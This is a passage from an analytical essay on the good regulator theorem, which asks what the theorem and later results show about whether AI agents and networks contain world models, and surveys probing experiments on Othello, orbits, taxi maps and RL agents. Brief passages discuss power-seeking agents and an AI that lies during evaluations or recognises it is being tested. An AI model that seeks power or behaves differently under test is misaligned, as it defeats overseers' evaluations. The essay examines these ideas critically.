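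It is also unclear what some AI systems regulate. A language model in training predicts text that already exists, and its predictions don't change the text. If the prediction is treated as an action and its accuracy as the outcome, the system in the theorem's sense is a body of text. It would take a further argument to show that the language model also models the world the text describes.

The 1970 paper supports only the claim that a good regulator is a model, and only in the function reading. Even then, the regulator must achieve the lowest possible outcome entropy, use no needless randomness and have full access to the state. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and works from a conversation instead of the state of the world, and nobody knows the lowest outcome entropy it could reach.

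The paper doesn't support the move from saying that a regulator "is" a model to saying that it "contains" one, since a huge lookup table could implement the same function. Thobani argues that the problem is that the theorem's definition of a model leaves out prediction. For him, an internal model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions. Wentworth proved a theorem about what a regulator must store, but it requires several conditions that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't.

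Even if every capable system did contain a world model, neither conclusion in the last step would follow. The model could be in a form that nobody knows how to read, and the system might not use it to plan. A weather simulation, for example, contains a model of the atmosphere but doesn't plan.

### Wentworth on bacteria and markets

Wentworth treated the last step as an open problem. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that many systems look as if they are modelling the world, and that he wanted a way to work out their world model from their low-level behaviour. He had published his repaired theorem the year before, so he evidently didn't think it had solved this problem.

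His first example was *E. coli*. He said that biologists always describe the bacterium as collecting information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical systems, occasionally with feedback loops. They have no method for getting from the equations to the goals and world models they talk about.

This is a fair criticism of the talk about goals. It is a little unfair to biologists about models, because Sontag's theorem gives a way to rewrite a cell's equations so that an internal model appears as a separate block. But this model is tiny, and the method works only for cells that adapt. Nobody has a comparable method for a large neural network.

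Wentworth's other example concerns goals. Coherence theorems are supposed to show that if nobody can extract free money from a trading system, the system acts as if it maximises expected utility. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so he expected to find a utility function for a market. He found instead that even an ideal market need not have one. The prices at which a market will trade Apple shares for Google shares can depend on how wealth moved between traders earlier, and the theorems relied on the unstated assumption that such history doesn't matter. Like the good regulator theorem, they seemed to show what a successful system must be like, but the conclusion depended on an assumption that few people had noticed.

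### How forum writers use the theorem

Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish informally. The page for Wentworth's post lists 46 other posts and comments that link to it. Many of them don't argue from the theorem, and one only reports the results of a vote. A reader of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* thought it would be sad if a lot of work cited the theorem because people believed its title without checking the proof.

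A commenter on Wentworth's post drew the boldest conclusion, that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". The commenter found it amazing that this could be proved, at least under plausible conditions, but was relying on Wentworth's theorem, not the original, and admitted to lacking the mathematics to check the proof. An earlier comment also allowed that some facts about the environment might not matter in training, in which case a network would store only what had mattered so far.

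Wentworth agreed with the outline but said that applying his theorem to a particular network would require carefully deciding what counts as the system, the regulator and the inputs. His theorem also assumes optimal decisions and the least possible stored information, and training guarantees neither, so the claim needs a different result to support it. The commenter wanted someone to publish the argument as a paper that others could cite as a building block, as people came to use the 1970 title.

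In a draft summary of the post, another reader suggested that a network's weights count as a model of the world because they hold information from its training data. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data, so they nearly always hold such information, and no regulator theorem is needed to show it. A different result would be needed to establish whether the weights amount to a model that could predict anything.

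A third reader wondered whether one could prove that "optimally power-seeking agents (minimizing information costs) must model the world". The reader reasoned that power is the ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent that wants power has to know how well it could do at each of them. Wentworth replied that he would expect such a theorem to hold, but both treated it as a conjecture. A proof would show that power-seeking requires a world model, whereas the alignment argument has to show that having a world model leads to power-seeking.

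*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, a post from August 2025, applies both versions of the theorem to tests of AI systems. It treats a test as a regulator that should produce "pass" if the system has, say, fixed a bug, and "fail" if it hasn't. It argues that as AI systems take on more complicated tasks, the evaluator will have to "get more and more complicated" too, until it resembles the deterministic model of the original theorem. Tests of honesty would require something more like Wentworth's version, a partial model of the AI system built from its actions.

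The theorem doesn't support this use. If the outcome is the verdict, an evaluator that passes everything has an outcome entropy of zero, which makes it optimal by the 1970 measure. If the outcome is instead whether the verdict is correct, the simplest optimal evaluator is a function with two values, pass and fail, however complicated the AI system is. Working out which value to give may well take a complicated evaluator, but the theorem doesn't cover how a regulator arrives at its actions.

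The author's practical worry does not depend on the theorem. A system that lies during a test may intend to deceive, or it may have recognised a test in which it was supposed to lie. A commenter replied that hidden properties are hard to measure in any science and did not see the connection with regulators. The commenter advised measuring simple things and validating them extensively, for example by changing the wording and the incentives and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

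In a comment on Harwood's explanation, the reader who quoted the original theorem with "contain" in place of "be" applies it to AI alignment. The reader rightly says that everything depends on what the system is and what counts as a model of it. The reader argues that an AI system that acts in the world ends up regulating people as well as its own outputs, and that a fixed list of human values is an inadequate model because people keep revising their values. This warning is sensible, but the reader's further claim that the theorem implies that alignment "requires a functional model of intelligence" is unsupported. The theorem would at most require the best regulator's actions to be a function of what people value at the time, without requiring the regulator to reproduce how they came to value it.

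### The ethical regulator theorem

Mick Ashby, of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive in London, made the theorem part of a proposal for controlling superintelligent machines. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) lists nine things that he considers necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. Six make it effective: purpose, truth, variety, predictability, intelligence and influence. The other three are ethics, integrity and transparency. He intends the list for people, companies and courts as well as machines.

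Variety is another name for the law of requisite variety. Predictability means having sufficiently accurate models of the regulated system "and of the regulator itself", which Ashby says is "nothing other than the good regulator theorem". That claim is unsupported, because this definition goes well beyond the theorem. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't mention accuracy or prediction, and the regulator is not part of the system it regulates.

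Ashby also expresses effectiveness as a product:

effectiveness = purpose × truth × variety × predictability × intelligence × influence,

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. He doesn't think anyone can calculate meaningful values, but he does draw the conclusion that a regulator with almost none of one factor is almost useless. The putter fixed at 63 degrees is a counterexample. It predicts nothing, so its effectiveness should be zero, and yet the ball always goes in.

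To prove that the nine are necessary, he asks of each one whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it, and suggests covering that part of a diagram with a thumb. For sufficiency, he says that he knows of no system that needs anything else, and that he will add another item to the list if someone finds one. The result is better described as a checklist than a theorem, because he can extend it whenever it fails.

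As a checklist it has some merit. Evaluators can use it to consider how a system could fail on each of the nine points, how the system could be improved and whether it is adequate, and the checklist calls for an audit trail so that people can reconstruct decisions. Ashby also noticed that "good" is ambiguous, because a regulator can regulate well without being ethical. But he resolved the ambiguity by replacing "good" with "effective", and the abstract of an earlier version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* contains the phrase "every effective regulator" that *On Controllability of AI* quoted.

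The table summarises these uses.

| Source | Version of the theorem | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment on Wentworth's post | Repaired | Networks trained on complex tasks will build and use internal models | Needs a different result |
| Draft summary of Wentworth's post | Repaired | A network's weights can be thought of as a model of the world | Needs a different result |
| Comment on power-seeking | Repaired | Optimally power-seeking agents must model the world | None, since it is a conjecture |
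| *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* | Both | Evaluators must become more complicated as AI systems do | Unsupported |
| Comment on Harwood's explanation | Original | Alignment requires a functional model of intelligence | Unsupported |
| *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* | Original | Effective regulators need accurate models of the system and of themselves | Unsupported |

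### Othello and hidden states

Suppose two networks give the same answer to every input, one by looking it up and the other by keeping track of its surroundings. The 1970 theorem cannot distinguish them, because it refers only to what a regulator does. An experimenter can distinguish them by examining their internal activity, usually by training a probe, a small program that predicts some fact about the environment from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the internal-state reading is correct for that fact. The experimenter can then alter the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match, which shows whether the network uses the information.

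The best-known early experiments used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and found that a probe could recover the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match the new board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

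Later work looks for beliefs instead of facts. Suppose a source prints letters in one of two hidden modes, equally likely at first. It prints F 90 percent of the time in the first mode and 30 percent in the second. After one F, the probability of the first mode is 0.45/0.60, or 75 percent. If the source has a 20 percent chance of switching modes before the next letter, the probability of the first mode falls to 65 percent, and the chance of another F is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 69 percent. The probabilities of the two modes make up the belief state, which contains all the information an ideal predictor needs about the letters so far.

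According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers first showed in 2024 that a small transformer trained on such a source contains a linear image of its belief states. When the source has three hidden modes, the possible belief states can form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the network's activity.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the result to six open language models that nobody had trained for the task. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, 30 of which they had designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the models' internal activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model's predictions stayed about as good when the researchers set the part of its activity that represented the belief state to the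 correct one, but became much worse when they set it to an unrelated one.

The models' behaviour alone would not have been enough to establish this. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail, typically predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that looks at only the last three to five letters, so a shortcut of that kind could have explained its predictions. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, so their result doesn't show how often language models form belief states in ordinary use.

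*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a more natural test, in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced the text used to train a network. The network's belief state was a noisier version of an ideal observer's.

Harwood's version of the good regulator theorem also refers to such beliefs, but it describes only behaviour and would be just as true of a network with no internal belief states. The experiments are stronger evidence that these networks have internal belief states than that they have world models, because the networks only predicted letters and could not act on the source.

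### Predicting planets without Newton

A probe can find information that a network doesn't rely on when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested networks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by teaching them a new task from a small amount of data. A network that had learned the laws behind its training data should build on them when it generalises.

They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

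m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

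Their results for Othello were similar. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks on a few examples and checked how the networks labelled other games. Two games that lead to the same board should get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.703 on the first test and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. One without that earlier training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so the training had not helped.

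The networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. Similarly, in the three-state example, one of the best regulators acts the same way in s1 and s3, so it never has to tell them apart. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes the general point that knowing the state of the world is sufficient but not necessary for predicting the next step.

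These findings are consistent with the earlier probe results, because a network can keep track of the board while it plays and still not use the board state when it learns an unrelated labelling task. But they show that a successful probe is weak evidence for a general-purpose world model.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the planetary network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn during training which bins were next to each other, and it never fully did. A linear probe of the codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, so the network couldn't locate a planet precisely enough to work out its distance from the sun.

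Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force on the planet | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the orbit | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

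The network with the short view computed forces, as Newton did. The one with the long view fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it, which is closer to Kepler's method. It also predicted better, so choosing by performance alone would have meant picking the network without Newton's mechanics.

Liu and colleagues think only the force-based network learned the mechanism, and they speculate that only such a network would work in situations very unlike its training data. They didn't test this, but a world model has to predict the effects of actions, and an ellipse plausibly doesn't help predict what happens when something pushes the planet off course.

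### A street map that behaviour concealed

It can also be a mistake to infer an accurate world model from competent performance. In 2024, Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The best one made legal turns 99 percent of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its routes was full of streets that don't exist. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

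Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. A working model needs the transitions between intersections. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe found the correct next intersection 89 percent of the time, including at intersections it had not been trained on.

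The network also used the map. Beckmann and colleagues altered the network's activity so that its map placed the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination, and checked whether it chose the turn to the destination from there. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94 percent of the intersections they could test. They also found a separate "compass" that represented the direction of the destination. Without the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

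The network made illegal turns because it misidentified the taxi's location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping codes, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the current intersection becomes weak enough for the signal for another to replace it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. In one test, 8.5 percent of rides included an illegal turn. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection reduced this to 2.7 percent.

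A network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes instead of random ones also had a compass that steered it, but only 17 percent of intersections could be identified with 90 percent accuracy. Whether a network has a good map thus depends on details of its training that the good regulator theorem doesn't cover.

### Controllers with poor models

Taxi routes and orbits are prediction tasks. The experiments closest to Conant and Ashby's subject use agents that control something, and some of these agents have a component that their designers call a world model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong. Probes recovered the game state from both simulators, and changing their internal representations changed their predictions to match.

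Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, asked for more than that. They call a model faithful if it keeps all the information about the state s and if, for every action a,

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Here f is how the environment changes, r translates the environment's state into the model's internal code, and f̂ is the model's prediction. The equation means that translating the state and then predicting gives the same result as letting the environment change and then translating. The 12-hour clock face satisfies the equation but is not faithful by their definition, because it does not distinguish morning from afternoon.

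They tested three kinds of agent on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each agent's model received the start of an episode and a list of actions, and had to predict the rest without further observations. Two of the three kinds, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, controlled their environments well even though their models' predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. When these agents worked from images, their predictions for the cart and pole diverged from the actual outcome within 0.6 seconds.

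The models did contain much of the relevant information. Probes recovered positions with small errors and velocities with larger ones. The internal-state reading was therefore largely correct for these agents, but the working-model reading failed for the component that was supposed to be the working model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the agents had learned shortcuts for their tasks, or that other parts of their networks held the missing predictive information. Because of the second possibility, the experiment doesn't rule out a working model elsewhere in the agents.

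The third kind of agent, LeWM, first learns to predict its environment without rewards, then uses its predictions to plan. It could not rely on shortcuts learned from rewards, and its predictions were not accurate enough for it to perform well.

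## Results that support stronger claims

Experiments on trained networks show what particular agents contain, but a claim about every regulator of some kind requires a theorem. Several theorems proved since 1970 support claims that Conant and Ashby's does not.

The easiest claims to repair are those that use the as-if reading but concern a regulator with incomplete information. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers these, provided that the regulator reaches the lowest possible outcome entropy and never varies its actions needlessly. Claims about what is inside a regulator need other results.

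### Information needed for control

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much a controller can achieve without information about the system. They compared two kinds of control. An open-loop or "blind" controller acts in a way that doesn't depend on the system's state, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller's action does depend on the state. If X is the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the action, then

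H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C).

B is the most entropy any blind controller could remove. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the system is a fair bit, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping a fair bit gives another fair bit, so a blind controller achieves nothing and B is zero. A controller that sees the bit perfectly can flip it only when it is 1. The bit then always ends up as 0, and the controller has removed one bit of entropy using one bit of information. If the controller misreads the bit 10 percent of the time, the final bit is wrong one time in ten and has an entropy of

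0.1 log₂ 10 + 0.9 log₂ (10/9) = 0.469 bits.

The controller has removed 0.531 bits, which is also exactly how much information its action carries about the original bit.

A short proof starts from the observation in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) that, once the action c is known, a closed-loop controller is a blind controller acting on a narrower range of states. It can therefore reduce the remaining entropy by at most B, so H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ B for every action. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. The bound follows because H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C) and H(X|C) = H(X) − I(X; C).

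*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a guide to the theorem, explains that this argument works only if B is the maximum over every possible starting distribution. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at position 0, 1 or 2, which gives 1.585 bits of entropy. One action moves it from 1 to 0, another moves it from 2 to 0, and neither has any other effect. A blind controller can remove only 0.667 bits from this start. A controller that sees the switch can always bring it to 0, which removes all 1.585 bits. If it tosses a coin to choose an action when the switch is already at 0, its action carries only 0.667 bits about the starting position. The controller has then removed more bits than the blind controller's reduction and the information in its own action add up to. The theorem still holds because a blind controller could remove a whole bit if the switch started at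 0 or 1 with equal probability, so B is 1.

A writer therefore has to work out B before citing the theorem, and B can be large. The putter fixed at 63 degrees always succeeds because the ground slopes, so the bound doesn't require it to have any information. The 2025 guide compares ear plugs, which block noise without measuring it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

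The theorem's main advantage over the 1970 one is that the controller doesn't have to be optimal. If a controller removes three bits of entropy and no blind controller could remove more than one, it must have at least two bits of information about the system, even if another controller could do better. The theorem is also useful when every available action increases entropy. In a chaotic system, for example, small differences grow with time. If even the gentlest action doubles them at each step, then B, the most entropy a blind controller can remove, is −1 bit, and a controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the state within a fixed range.

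The original bound covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar result for the physical entropy of systems that a controller acts on repeatedly. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to a wider class of costs. This extension matters because low entropy is only part of good control, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged in 2000.

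The bound supports only a weak claim about a regulator's internal state, because a wire could carry the same information. The 2025 guide therefore treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

In his commentary for the Santa Fe Institute, Crutchfield re-examines the 1970 paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies the smallest models that can predict a process. He also lists an earlier article by Conant on the same subject, *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969). The commentary is a good source for the 1970 paper's place in research on complex systems, but a writer who needs to show that a regulator contains something should cite a theorem.

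### A stored summary of the system

Wentworth's main theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which some readers call the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, is about what a regulator stores. The regulator receives some data and keeps only a summary. New data then determine which of many possible decisions, or "games", it faces, and it must act using only the summary and the new data.

The theorem has four conditions:

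- The regulator makes the decisions that maximise expected utility.
- The data arrive in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep something from the earlier stage until it acts.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later data can present enough different games. Whenever two sets of early data imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best action differs in at least one game.

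Under these conditions, the summary corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the system's states given the early data.

Suppose a farmer reads a barometer in the morning and writes a note. In the afternoon, a neighbour offers the farmer a ticket that pays £1 if it rains the next day, and the farmer must decide from the note alone whether to buy it. Readings A and B both imply a 70 percent chance of rain, C implies 60 percent and D implies 20 percent. If the ticket can have any price, the note must distinguish A from C, because at 65p the farmer should buy after A and refuse after C. It doesn't need to distinguish A from B, since the right decision is the same at every price, so the shortest adequate scheme has three possible notes, one for each probability of rain. If the ticket always costs 50p, the last condition fails, because A and C lead to the same decision, and the farmer needs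 only to write "buy" or "refuse".

The proof has the same two parts. Early data with the same implications get the same summary because storage is minimal, and early data with different implications get different summaries because sharing one would lead to a worse choice in some game. The second part doesn't require minimal storage, so a writer who can't show that a brain or network stores as little as possible can still use it, if the other conditions hold, to argue that the summary contains everything the early data revealed about the system.

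This is a strong version of the internal-state reading. It is weaker than the working-model reading because the summary gives the probabilities of the system's states but may not include a rule for how those states change. The result also requires optimal decisions, which few real regulators make.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that decisions be optimal. In its setting, an agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. The agent's regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it loses by betting badly.

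For example, suppose a robot can be in either of two corridors that look identical, and only its earlier route shows which one it is in. It bets on whether going through the door at the end will lead to a charging point, which happens 90 percent of the time in the first corridor and 10 percent in the second. If it remembers the route, it can win 90 percent of its bets in both. If its memory doesn't distinguish the corridors, it has to bet the same way in each, or randomise in the same way. Always betting on finding the charging point loses nothing in the first corridor and eight ninths of the achievable success in the second, for an average regret of 44 percent. Randomising gives the same average. A robot with a lower average regret across the two corridors must therefore have something in its memory that distinguishes them.

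A wire from the sensors would not be enough here, since the robot's latest observation is the same in both places. Nayebi's theorem is probably the best one to cite for the claim that a capable agent with partial information needs a memory of its surroundings. If only a few of the tasks depend on which corridor the robot is in, the robot could have low regret overall without remembering, so its regret must be lower before the theorem implies that it has a memory. Nayebi points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

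Nayebi also compares one kind of required memory, which tracks the set of conditions the agent is in, to the effects of emotion on behaviour. The proof shows only that the agent must distinguish conditions that reverse its bets, not that it has emotions, and Nayebi makes no claim about subjective experience.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Showing that an agent has a summary of the present is not enough to show that it can predict the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that one can recover a predictive model from the behaviour of any agent that pursues a wide enough range of goals well enough. Their paper is titled *General agents contain world models*, but is also cited as *General agents need world models*.

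The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the state, has at least two possible actions and never randomises. It receives a goal made of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and some goals offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

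Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of up to 501. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the bound for 51 steps is 0.021, about twice P, so the agent may encode almost no information about that event.

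In this method, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals and watches its first action. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time, and the agent must pull it ten times. One goal is for the door to open more than r times, and the other is for it to open at most r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times and a 38 percent chance of opening more than seven times, so an optimal agent chooses "more than" when r is 6 and "at most" when r is 7. An observer who knows nothing about the lever can infer from this switch that it opens the door between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to about 69.4 to 70.4 percent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment. An imperfect agent may switch at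 slightly the wrong number, which is why δ appears in the bound.

Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about the probabilities from agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Such an agent can do well by knowing which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work. Nayebi connects this with the weakness of the 1970 theorem, in which a constant action can be optimal for a single step but may fail when a task takes several steps.

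Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was far simpler than anything a language model or a robot deals with.

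An earlier theorem, in Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), is about agents that must adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Adapting to these changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a machine's temperature and its warning light always change in the same step. An agent can pursue any goal in the normal environment without knowing which causes the other, but if somebody might disconnect the light, the agent needs to know. The 2024 theorem therefore supports causal claims about robust agents, while the 2025 theorem supports claims about agents that handle many goals.

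Neither kind of competence guarantees knowledge of what would have happened in a particular case. Nayebi proves that even a perfect set of transition probabilities generally doesn't determine this. For example, if pushing a door and pulling it each work half the time, those probabilities don't determine whether a push would have worked on an occasion when a pull failed.

### Agents that randomise or see little

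Many AI systems randomise, and hardly any see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to both cases.

For the result to apply to an agent that randomises, the agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half, and its choices carry no information about the environment. Randomising also loosens the error bound, which rises from 0.075 to 0.121 for a probability of 0.5, goals of 101 steps and an agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible rate.

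The extension to partial information is more surprising, because it covers worlds in which every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them, and have no deadline. In the lever example, an agent could wander and act at random until it had pulled the lever ten times. It would only have to decide at the start which number of openings was more likely, and it might achieve its goal without knowing it had done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

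Nayebi's bets are about observations, so they suit claims about animals and robots better, but they still don't recover the full dynamics of the hidden world. If an agent only bets at even odds, it makes the same choices for a 60 percent chance as for a 90 percent chance. Finding out which probabilities it is using requires offering it the same bet at many different odds.

### Whether a recoverable model is inside the agent

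Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities as a world model, and they show that the agent's policy determines one. A policy specifies what the agent would do for every goal and every history, so an agent could in principle follow it by looking up each action in an enormous table. The information about the lever would be spread across the entries for "at most six", "at most seven" and so on, and no part of the table would simulate the lever.

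They accept most of this. They write that their theorem shows that the model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They do argue that a network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. But the activations for one goal at one moment only have to determine the next action. Under the theorem, the information must be somewhere in the network's responses to many goals, so a probe of the network's activity during a single task could find very little of it.

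The lookup table is impractical for a general agent. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so the table would soon become too large to store. A real agent needs a more compact way to choose its actions, which makes a reusable internal model more plausible but does not prove that the agent has one.

The answer also depends on how one defines a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes a broad usage in which even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is enough to establish a world model in that sense. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires an internal belief about hidden states and a mechanism for updating it, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem supports the claim that an agent contains enough information to predict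 the effects of its actions. Supporting the working-model reading requires looking inside the agent, as researchers did with the network trained on taxi routes.

Another objection is that the theorem assumes most of what it proves. The choices about the lever are nearly bets on the probability that the method recovers, so it isn't surprising that an agent that chooses well has information about that probability. In partial reply, Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and they expect many other sets to work. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that don't randomise. This weakens the assumption, but anyone who applies the theorem to a real AI system still has to show that the system succeeds at suitable goals nearly as often as possible, and a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show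 that.

The method can also miss knowledge. An agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail the competence condition. A probe might then find information that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal.

### A model in an observer's description

Virgo and colleagues treat the model as part of an observer's description of an agent, so their theorem covers artificial life agents with no visible model. A theorem about internal machinery would have to treat those agents as exceptions.

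The observer first chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then interprets each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set.

A thermostat, which falls outside the 1970 theorem, shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, it warms through 20 to 21, where the heater turns off, then cools through 20 back to 19. The heater is on only at 19 and 20, and off only at 20 and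 21. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the temperature is 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off.

These beliefs also change sensibly. A person who thought the room was at 19 or 20 degrees and knew the heater was on would expect 20 or 21 next. On reading 21, the person would conclude that it was 21. The thermostat's new belief, 20 or 21, is less precise but consistent with that conclusion. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way, as long as it never rules out something the evidence leaves possible. They prove that an observer can attribute such beliefs to every good regulator, and that according to these beliefs the regulator always keeps to acceptable states.

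The beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices. If the observer accepts any temperature from 18 to 22, the group can include more combinations, and when the heater is on, the same thermostat believes the temperature is between 18 and 21. The thermostat's behaviour limits the possible interpretations but doesn't narrow them to one.

The theorem also covers an animal that regulates its own body. In this case, the acceptable states are states of the animal, such as a safe blood temperature, while the beliefs are still about its environment. This supplies the step missing from Conant and Ashby's remarks about the brain, but only for a model that an observer attributes to the animal.

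Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may amount to very little, as with the doorstop. At the other extreme, they expect the beliefs of a detective who eliminates suspects to reflect what the detective really knows. They leave open how to measure where an agent falls between the two, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. Their proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It supports the claim that an observer can describe a good regulator as if it had beliefs and acted on them, and a writer who cites it should mention the observer.

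### Which result to cite

The table includes the internal model principle, which is still the right citation for controllers that cancel disturbances.

| Claim | What to cite | Main conditions | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator with incomplete information acts as though it had worked out the probabilities of the system's states | *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* | Lowest outcome entropy and no needless variation in its actions | As-if |
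| A controller needs at least a certain amount of information about the system | Touchette and Lloyd | It removes more entropy than any blind controller could, in one action | Weak internal-state |
| A controller contains something that can generate the disturbances it cancels | The internal model principle | The error goes to zero, even after small changes to the system | Internal-state, about the disturbances |
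| A regulator stores a summary of what it has learned about the system | *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | Optimal decisions, data in stages, minimal storage and enough different games | Internal-state |
| A capable agent needs a memory of its surroundings | Nayebi | Low average regret on tasks that depend on the past | Internal-state |
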